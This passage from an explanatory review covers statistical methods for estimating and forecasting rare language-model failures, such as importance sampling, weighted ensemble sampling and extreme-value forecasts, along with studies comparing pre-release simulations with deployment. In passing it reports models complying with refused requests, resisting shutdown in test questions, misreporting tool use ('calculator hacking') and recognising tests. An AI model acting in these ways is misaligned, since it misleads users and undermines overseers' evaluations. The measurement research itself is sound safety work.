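Results on other metrics were mixed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. Most handled simulated technical faults well, but rewording the instructions lowered the success rates of many models. The newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. Their ability to tell their own successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

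Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. The formula could also explain the result, because when an agent improves from no successes in five runs to three, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Low consistency can therefore mean that a model has begun to solve harder tasks, and a flat score does not necessarily mean that agents have stopped improving.

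Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs a separate metric because agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from perfect.

Grading errors affected this study too. An earlier review had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key, so the group used only the other 26. A wrong answer in the key can make a good agent fail every time, which looks like a consistent weakness. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and brought the agents' stated confidence closer to their results, but it did not reliably raise their consistency.

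The group used a language model to grade the safety metrics and lists this as a limitation. Their five ordinary runs of each task add up to 955 runs per model. If every run had a one-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous failure, a tester would have about a 9% chance of seeing even one. The study therefore provides useful evidence about common inconsistency but little about failures as rare as those Angell and colleagues found.

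### Easy questions for the newest models

More recent models still answer some easy questions inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

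The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Google researchers then applied a stricter measure, family pass^4, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four runs. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 points lower on family pass^4 than on the share of families it could solve when allowed repeated attempts.

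A model passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct, so some drop was inevitable. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, a model would pass only 61% of families. The five best models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in a minority of families. A typical one of these models failed about 14% of families. Its average error rate was about 3%, and all its errors fell in the families it failed, so roughly one answer in five was wrong there.

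All five models scored 100% when allowed repeated attempts, so their failures were intermittent. Errors in the answer key are an unlikely explanation for these failures, since the models matched the key on some attempts. But the stricter measure combines repetition with changes to the question, so it does not show how much of the drop would remain if the prompts were identical.

The questions are easy for people, but the researchers included an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four runs. The results therefore do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

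Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the researchers calculated the confidence intervals by drawing 10,000 new samples of whole families, which avoided treating related answers as independent. With 136 families, a score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between the best models may be due to chance.

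None of these experiments shows how often the newest models give harmful answers to requests they normally refuse. The five models that Angell and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025 and answered without reasoning first. Newer models may fail much less often, which would make repeated runs impractical as a test. If a model gave a harmful answer to a request once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Testing all 313 requests this way would mean generating and grading more than 900 million answers.

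## How can a failure too rare to observe directly be measured?

When testers run an unchanged model many times and see no failures, they can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the limit:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A model that failed more often than 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of producing n clean runs, so after n clean runs testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. But 3,000 clean runs only rule out rates above one in 1,000 at that confidence, and a model with that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

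Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than putting an upper limit on it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a failure with probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ runs. A single failure is a poor basis for an estimate because the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 10 million runs at a failure rate of one in 100,000.

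Several research groups have therefore turned to methods that produce more failures per run and then correct for having done so.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for rare events. Testers sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each output to cancel the effect of the alteration.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. The original model's failure rate is a sum over all possible outputs, and multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

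failure rate = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

The last expression is an average over the altered model's outputs in which each failure counts as its likelihood ratio, P(x)/Q(x), instead of 1. Testers can therefore draw k outputs from the altered model, add the likelihood ratios of the failures and divide by k. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

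In an invented example, the original model fails once in 10,000 runs and an altered version fails once in five. Each failing output is 2,000 times as likely in the altered model, so each failure it produces counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. In 500 runs, the altered model produces about 100 failures, which add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's failure rate, 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 9%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 1.25 million runs to reach the same precision.

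Real alterations raise the probability of some failures more than others. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences between the original and altered models multiply. If the altered model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole output becomes about 17,000 times more likely. The weights that correct for the alteration can then vary so much that the estimate depends mostly on a few outputs.

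Angell and colleagues, who had counted harmful answers in 10,000 direct runs per request, tested whether importance sampling could recover the same rates with less computation. They altered the same five models to refuse less often. Stronger alterations produced more harmful answers but also made the weights vary more, so they used a tenth of the requests to select the version of each model expected to give the steadiest estimates. They could also bring an altered model closer to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first part of an answer.

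Estimates from 1,000 altered runs per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct runs. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs than direct sampling would require, and they could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 runs. The method also worked for two faults on ordinary prompts, flattering the user and inventing facts, and it helped most where the fault was rarest.

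The check against direct runs is weakest for the rarest failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 direct runs yield only about one harmful answer, and the comparison left out requests that yielded none. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was five in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible number of direct runs to confirm.

An unbiased estimate can also be wrong nearly every time. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a rate of one in 20,000, and the altered model often produces the first kind but produces the second only once in a million runs. A test of 500 runs will almost always contain only the first kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and nothing in the results will show that the second kind is missing. About once in 2,000 tests, a failure of the second kind will appear with a weight of 50 and push the estimate above 10%, a thousand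 times the true rate. Over many tests, these estimates average to the true rate, but neither is useful to a tester who runs the test once.

The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. But building this model would require already knowing the failure rate.

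### Giving promising outputs more continuations

Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model unaltered and changes how testers divide their runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, brought the method to language models. It takes advantage of the fact that a model writes one token at a time, so software can pause an answer, copy it and continue each copy separately. The procedure has four steps:

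1. The software starts N answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N, and the original model writes the first part of each.
2. At a checkpoint, the software sorts the partial answers into groups, called bins, according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. It gives each occupied bin about the same number of places. It fills these by drawing partial answers from the bin at random, in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among those drawn. Some partial answers are copied several times and others disappear.
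4. The model continues all the answers to the next checkpoint, and the process repeats. Once the answers are complete, the weights of the failures add up to the estimated failure rate.

Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look likely to fail. The software puts those two in one bin and divides their combined weight of 0.02 among 50 continuations, giving each a weight of 0.0004. The other 98 answers share another 50 continuations, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five continuations from the first bin fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Direct sampling would have continued each of the two suspect answers only once. If each had a 10% chance of failing, direct sampling would have seen neither fail 81% of the time.

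The estimate is unbiased because the weights compensate for both copying and deletion. If two partial answers with weights of 0.01 and 0.02 compete for one place, the winner receives their joint weight of 0.03. The first wins with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Writing f₁ and f₂ for their chances of ending in failure, their expected contribution to the estimate is

0.03 × (f₁/3 + 2f₂/3) = 0.01f₁ + 0.02f₂

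which is what it would have been if both had continued. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the software forms the bins, even if it does so at random.

But precision depends on how well the bins are formed. Liu and colleagues measured how often TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, continues a particular opening with toxic text. In about a million direct runs, the rate was 1.24 in 100,000. They then ran 40 tests of 14,336 outputs each for several ways of forming bins, and calculated how many direct runs would have given the same precision as one weighted run.

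With random bins, each weighted run was worth only 0.18 direct runs. Sorting by the toxicity of the text so far raised this to only 0.38, probably because the beginning of a story rarely shows how it will end. Sorting first by the model's internal activity and later by the toxicity score worked best, and three versions of this method gave 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2.

A doubling is a modest gain, and single tests were still imprecise, with a standard deviation larger than the failure rate even for the best version. But only about 3% of that version's tests gave an estimate of zero, whereas direct sampling with 14,336 runs would find no failures 84% of the time. For two of the versions, the average estimate over all tests was within about 1% and 4% of the direct result. Some of that closeness must be luck, because the direct result came from only about 13 failures in a million runs and so had a standard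 error of 28%.

Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this task. The spread of its estimates implies that each run gave about as much information as 0.6 direct runs, whereas the original experiments found a 10- to 20-fold saving. The two results don't contradict each other, because the model, the failure and the settings all differed, but they show that the saving depends heavily on the task.

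On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 outputs per test, weighted ensemble sampling improved precision only for the rarest failure. For two requests, which produced harmful answers 2.6% and 3.8% of the time, it was no more precise than direct sampling would have been with the same number of outputs. For a third, with a rate of 0.25%, its estimates varied less than half as much as those from direct sampling would have. Liu and colleagues ran only five tests per request, which is too few to measure the variation well.

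Weighted ensemble sampling had a clearer advantage when they changed the definition of failure after generating the outputs. On another story, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old outputs, weighted ensemble sampling with bins based on internal activity gave estimates between 28 and 30. Angell and colleagues' method gave 12, because its altered model mostly produced outputs that met the original definition and few that met only the new one. This matters because developers do revise their definitions of harm.

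### Rewriting an output again and again

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied a similar model, TinyStories-8M, and asked how often it writes stories that are very hard to read. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index:

index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six and a score of 14 to a university student, so a high score is a kind of failure for a model meant for young children.

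To find such stories, the group used transition path sampling. The software takes a complete story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new version scores at least as high as the old one, it becomes the current story. If it scores lower, it still does so with probability

e^(−b × drop in score)

where b sets the strength of the bias towards high scores. With b = 2, a drop of one point has a 14% chance of acceptance and a drop of four points has a 0.03% chance. After many rewrites, stories appear in proportion to their original probability multiplied by e^(b × score).

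Dorman and colleagues then used a form of umbrella sampling to undo the bias. Suppose scores of 10 and 14 are equally common in a sample with b = 2. The bias favours 14 over 10 by a factor of e^(2 × 4), or about 3,000, so the unbiased model must produce a score of 14 about 3,000 times less often than a score of 10. If direct sampling shows that it scores 10 once in 1,000 stories, it scores 14 about once in three million. The group used ten bias strengths in each direction. Neighbouring strengths produced overlapping ranges of scores, so the group could link the samples to one another and to 200,000 direct runs.

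They compared this with about four million direct runs, which used a similar number of tokens, roughly 400 million. The direct runs produced few or no stories with extreme scores. The combined method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimate.

It also produced many examples of the rare outputs, which an estimate of their frequency would not provide. The stories with extreme scores were unsophisticated, and many were highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times in a row. The model gave some of these repetitive stories a surprisingly high probability, although nothing in its training stories resembled them. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model repeats itself when its output is far from what it has learned.

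Such stories also caused problems for the method. Under a strong bias, the software could get stuck on one extreme story because nearly every rewrite scored lower. The opening words also seldom changed, because changing them means discarding almost the whole story. The group excluded samples in which separate chains of rewrites disagreed, and capped the index at 15. Even so, some estimates for extreme scores changed by nearly 100% when the group doubled the length of the chains. The group thinks these estimates are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

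This method needs a graded score. If the grader only labels answers "safe" or "unsafe", nearly all rewrites of a safe answer get the same label, and the software cannot identify which are getting closer to failure. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a measure that rises gradually instead, such as a count of suspicious words, but this works only if the measure tracks the failure of interest.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

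Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If an event requires passing six thresholds, and one in ten of the remaining cases passes each one, its probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The method starts with a population of cases and sets a threshold that some of them pass. It replaces the others with copies of those that passed, then changes the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. It repeats this with higher thresholds until it reaches the event, then multiplies the pass rates to estimate the event's probability.

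*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this to a different question from the methods above, namely what share of random prompts would make a model choose a particular token. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompt. The shares ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

Text is hard to change gradually because replacing one word can change the model's output sharply. Parulekar and Liu therefore worked with activations, the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, taken from just before it chooses a token. Their score was the gap between the target token and the most likely alternative, and the event occurred when the target became the most likely token.

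They tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, against reference rates from about 4.3 billion random prompts. Its estimates were centred closer to the reference rates than those of the best earlier method, but were more scattered from token to token. Some methods that searched directly for prompts that produced the target token often found none, and so returned an estimate of zero.

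The software draws activations from a fitted approximation of their true distribution, which biases the estimate if the fit is poor in the tail. Some of the extreme activations it finds may also not correspond to any real prompt. The tests used prompts made of independent random tokens, so the results are weak evidence about prompts that people would write.

Parulekar and Liu's other contribution is a way of scoring the estimates themselves. Squared error, the usual choice, is misleading for rare events. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of three in a million, even though it could lead a developer to conclude that the failure is impossible. Some alternatives look at the ratio between the estimate and the truth, but they become infinite or undefined when the estimate is zero. For an estimate p of a true rate q, Parulekar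 and Liu use the penalty

∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. Multiplying the penalty by q^(α − 2) then makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the event is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. α sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate receive about the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large. At any setting, an estimator minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual expectation.

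The choice of penalty changed which method did best. With equal penalties, multilevel splitting beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, the earlier method did better because it usually overestimated. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer overestimates, but someone with limited time to investigate possible failures might not.

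### Methods from molecular simulation

Researchers used several of these methods to simulate molecules long before anyone applied them to language models. *Weighted-Ensemble Brownian Dynamics Simulations for Protein Association Reactions* (Huber and Kim, 1996) introduced the weighted ensemble algorithm to study how two proteins drift through a liquid and bind. Binding is rare in these simulations because the proteins have to meet in the right orientation, so a computer can spend nearly all its time simulating proteins that don't bind.

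Huber and Kim divided the path from separation to binding into bins, then copied simulations that reached sparsely populated bins and merged those in crowded ones. Their results agreed with direct simulation but took between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computer time. Liu and colleagues do much the same with partial answers.

The documentation for the simulation software WESTPA traces the splitting of weighted paths to work published in 1950, and the review *Thermodynamics and Kinetics of Drug-Target Binding by Molecular Simulation* credits von Neumann with conceiving the method. Researchers later extended it to other systems, including signalling in cells, which Donovan, Tapia and colleagues (2016) simulated in *Unbiased Rare Event Sampling in Spatial Stochastic Systems Biology Models*. The method is still used for molecules. For instance, Lynch, Pavlova and colleagues (2025)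 used it in *Weighted Ensemble Simulations Reveal Novel Conformations and Modulator Effects* to simulate proteins from the shell of the hepatitis B virus.

Dorman and colleagues, who are physicists, took umbrella sampling from molecular simulation, where researchers use it to calculate free energies. Transition path sampling also came from simulating physical systems. Parulekar and Liu trace multilevel splitting to statistical physics and particle simulation. Importance sampling is a general statistical tool with no special connection to molecules.

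None of these methods came from the fluorescence experiments on single enzymes. An experimenter watching a real molecule has to wait to see what it does next, and cannot return it to an earlier state or make 50 copies of it halfway through a reaction. Software can do both with a simulated molecule or a partly written answer. The methods carry over because text generation, like a molecular simulation, proceeds in random steps that each depend on the current state.

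The savings have been smaller for language models than for protein simulations. Huber and Kim reduced computer time about a thousandfold or more, while Liu and colleagues' best gain on the story task was about twofold. One likely reason is that distance and orientation show how close two proteins are to binding, but nobody has an equally good measure of how close a partial answer is to failure. The ideal measure would be the probability that the answer will eventually fail, but Yang and colleagues observe that, before the first token, this probability is the failure rate testers are trying to find.

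### What each method needs

The table compares the methods as these groups used them.

| Method | Access to the model | What the grader must provide | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | outputs only | a verdict on each output | too few failures |
| Importance sampling | weights and token probabilities | a verdict on each output | the altered model misses a kind of failure |
| Weighted ensemble | ability to continue partial outputs, plus internal activity for the best results | a verdict on each output, and often a score for partial ones | poor bins waste runs |
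| Transition path and umbrella sampling | ability to continue partial outputs | a graded score for each output | the search gets stuck |
| Multilevel splitting | internal activity | a graded score for each activation | activations that match no real prompt |

Outside testers usually lack access to the weights of leading commercial models, so they could not use importance sampling in the form that Angell and colleagues tested, though the developers could. Weighted ensemble sampling can run without access to the model's internal activity if it forms bins from the failure score alone, but on the story task this version was less precise than direct sampling. Transition path sampling requires the least access because it needs only text that the model generates.

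All the experiments used short texts or single tokens from small models. Long agent runs would be harder to test. Importance sampling multiplies likelihood ratios over every token the model writes, so their product would vary even more over hundreds of steps. To copy an agent halfway through a task, testers would also have to copy its files, databases and anything else it had changed. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations, using a second model to play the user, but they have not tested this.

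Better sampling does not correct a grader's mistakes, and can magnify them. In the first importance-sampling example, the altered model succeeds in 80% of runs and the original in 99.99%, so a typical success has a weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly marks one such success as a failure among 500 outputs, the error adds 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true failure rate. Methods that search for high scores have a related problem, because they also find outputs that score high only because the scoring is flawed. The readability index rated strings of repeated syllables as text for advanced readers, and a harmfulness score could likewise be high for unusable nonsense.

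## Can a small test predict the worst cases in deployment?

Even a precise measurement of how often a model fails on test prompts can miss the risk from prompts that only its users will write. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot for which one prompt in 100 million is likely to make it comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about 100. Running the same test prompts more often would not reveal dangerous prompts that are missing from the test.

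Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast the highest failure probability among unseen prompts. Testers first estimate the failure probability of each test prompt, which they can do from repeated runs or with a rare-event method. They then base the forecast on how quickly the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

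### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose a deployed model will receive n prompts with failure probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Jones and colleagues, who call prompts "queries", forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

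In a hypothetical deployment of 100,000 prompts, one prompt fails 2% of the time and each of the others fails once in a million runs. The worst-query risk is 2%, and the behaviour frequency at a 1% threshold is one in 100,000. The aggregate risk is about 11%, mostly from the 99,999 prompts that rarely fail. Jones and colleagues also found that the aggregate risk can be high when no single prompt is very likely to fail.

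### Extending the tail

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For example, 1% of prompts have a failure probability of at least Q(100). Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast the highest failure probability among n prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts can estimate Q(n) directly up to about n = 1,000, but larger values of n require extrapolation.

They first convert each failure probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the probabilities and has no upper limit. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

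ln(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

Here a is negative. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the failure probability gives a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks −ln Q(n) by a constant factor. To make the arithmetic easier, Q(n) can be written as 10^(−z), where z shrinks by the same factor.

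Suppose the top 1% of prompts starts at one failure in a million runs (z = 6) and the top 0.1% starts at one in 10,000 (z = 4). The factor is 4/6, or two-thirds. The forecast continues as follows.

| Number of prompts | z | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to errors in the test. If the top 0.1% of prompts started at one failure in 50,000 runs instead of one in 10,000, a fivefold difference, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.13% instead of 1.7%, a 13-fold difference. Errors of this size are easy to make because a test of 1,000 prompts contains only about one prompt from the top 0.1%.

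The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues chose one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is straight on this scale. They chose it by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it right, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

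### Forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse such tasks wrote 100,000 prompts for each chemical and topic. The researchers divided these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024.

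In most of these experiments, a failure meant producing one particular sentence that contained the forbidden information. Software can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence without sampling any answers, which made hundreds of thousands of measurements practical. But a model can reveal the same information with many other wordings.

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test prompts and a deployment of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These errors are large relative to the probabilities being forecast, which are very small because a model rarely produces one exact sentence. In absolute terms, the average error was less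 than two percentage points.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution, which means drawing a bell curve through the scores of all the test prompts. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The bell curve depends mainly on ordinary prompts, which predicted extreme ones poorly. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the Gumbel method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude but the bell curve's by only 0.08.

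The Gumbel method tends to overestimate, since its forecasts are too low less often than the roughly half of the time expected without bias. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this partly to how the method fits the line. It assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest of 1,000 test scores. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, the top score is on average rarer than that, so forecasts are too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but they warn against relying on this bias as a safety margin because its size depends on the shape of the tail.

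Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a more realistic definition of failure. They sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts per topic and checked each answer for a keyword, such as an essential ingredient. Their forecasts for the worst prompt in deployment were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three when assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the worst test prompt. When the worst test prompt failed less than half the time but the worst deployment prompt failed more than half the time, the method predicted this in 75% of cases. However, 500 answers are too few to measure failures as rare as one in 10,000, so the experiment mostly tested forecasts from failures that were fairly common.

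In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist a temporary shutdown, with varying system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message). The Gumbel forecasts were again more accurate than the bell-curve forecasts for individual questions, but the two methods were about equally accurate for scores that combined ten questions.

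### Measured harm on reworded requests

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer to a request, rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. They used importance sampling, which took little enough computation to repeat for thousands of prompts. To produce 7,725 prompts, they had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals.

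Rewording alone changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated failure rate was five in a trillion runs for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 in 1,000 for a rewording that asked for ways to "belittle" someone. The researchers confirmed the general effect by direct sampling. They ran 100 requests 100 times each on Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% when they used the wording of each request with the highest estimated risk. A benchmark with only one wording of each request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from users who phrase it differently.

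To predict the worst case among new prompts, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded prompts as a test and the rest as a deployment. If F is the share of test prompts with a failure probability at or below some threshold, then

chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds the threshold = 1 − F^n

For example, if 2% of test prompts fail more than 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 new prompts does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The predictions closely matched the results on the remaining 70%.

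This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula uses only the failure probabilities in the test, so it gives a zero chance of anything worse than the worst test prompt. The researchers also appear to have split the individual rewordings at random, in which case nearly every request in the deployment set also had a reworded version in the test. They suggest using their measurements in the Gumbel method, which could extend the forecast beyond the worst test prompt.

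### Prompts that the test lacks

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that the tail stays straight beyond the test, and that users do not adapt their prompts to the model's answers. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For prompts that the dataset marks as toxic, they calculated the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They split these prompts at random into test and deployment sets, so the first assumption held and the experiment tested whether the tail stays straight. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

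Even a fair sample can miss a whole kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that often works. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 90,000 prompts would contain about nine. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them describes only ordinary prompts. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the test scores contain no information about the trick.

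This may help explain why underestimates were less common in the original experiments. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts on a topic from the same instructions, so their prompts probably varied less than those of real users.

The shape of the tail caused forecast errors in both directions. Schwarzer and Niekum separately analyzed about 121,000 toxic or flagged prompts using one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and forecast the worst cases in deployments ten times the size of the test. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. One possible reason is that the scores level off near an upper limit, though further checks did not confirm this. Because the error changed direction with test size, a developer could not correct it by adding a fixed margin.

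Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that its highest scores fall closer to the forecast line. In small models, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about three on toxic WildChat prompts held out of training, while barely changing the models' other behaviour. They caution that the training might lower a model's risk score without making it safer, for example if the model learns to delay a harmful statement until after the part of the answer that the score covers.

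If the distribution of prompts changes after the test, the worst case can change greatly while the average hardly moves. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. For example, a new and dangerous kind of prompt that makes up two in every million has almost no effect on the average, but a deployment of a million prompts has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

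A tail probability means little unless testers specify which prompts it covers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often randomly generated prompts cause models to write excessively long or repetitive answers. Their method, a form of multilevel splitting, needs only a model's outputs, so they could also apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates depended substantially on how they generated the prompts. They present the results as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

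The assumption that users don't adapt is the least realistic for deliberate misuse. A person who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, and the experiment with Grok-3 shows how much even innocent rewording can achieve. Such a user is looking for the rare prompts that work, so a forecast based on random prompts will tend to overestimate how long it takes them to find one.

### Predictions compared with real use

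In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compared predictions made from test conversations with what happened after release. To make the predictions, the researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. A grader then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

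Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its advantage appeared mainly where rates had changed.

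The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software used in the simulation and in the live product. They estimate that with perfectly matched software, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked between releases therefore mattered fairly little for these misbehaviours.

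Conventional tests differ more from real use, and models can often detect that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Outside testers have no access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the old conversations were still useful for estimating how common a known misbehaviour would be.

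All these predictions concern average rates over many conversations, so they do not test whether the Gumbel method can forecast the worst prompt. A simulation of a million conversations, like any direct test of that size, would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause failures and correcting for the imbalance, which would be importance sampling applied to prompts. This could still miss failures that depend on a new ability, such as using a tool that earlier models lacked, because users of those models had no reason to ask for it.

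## What does an average hide when failures differ in severity?

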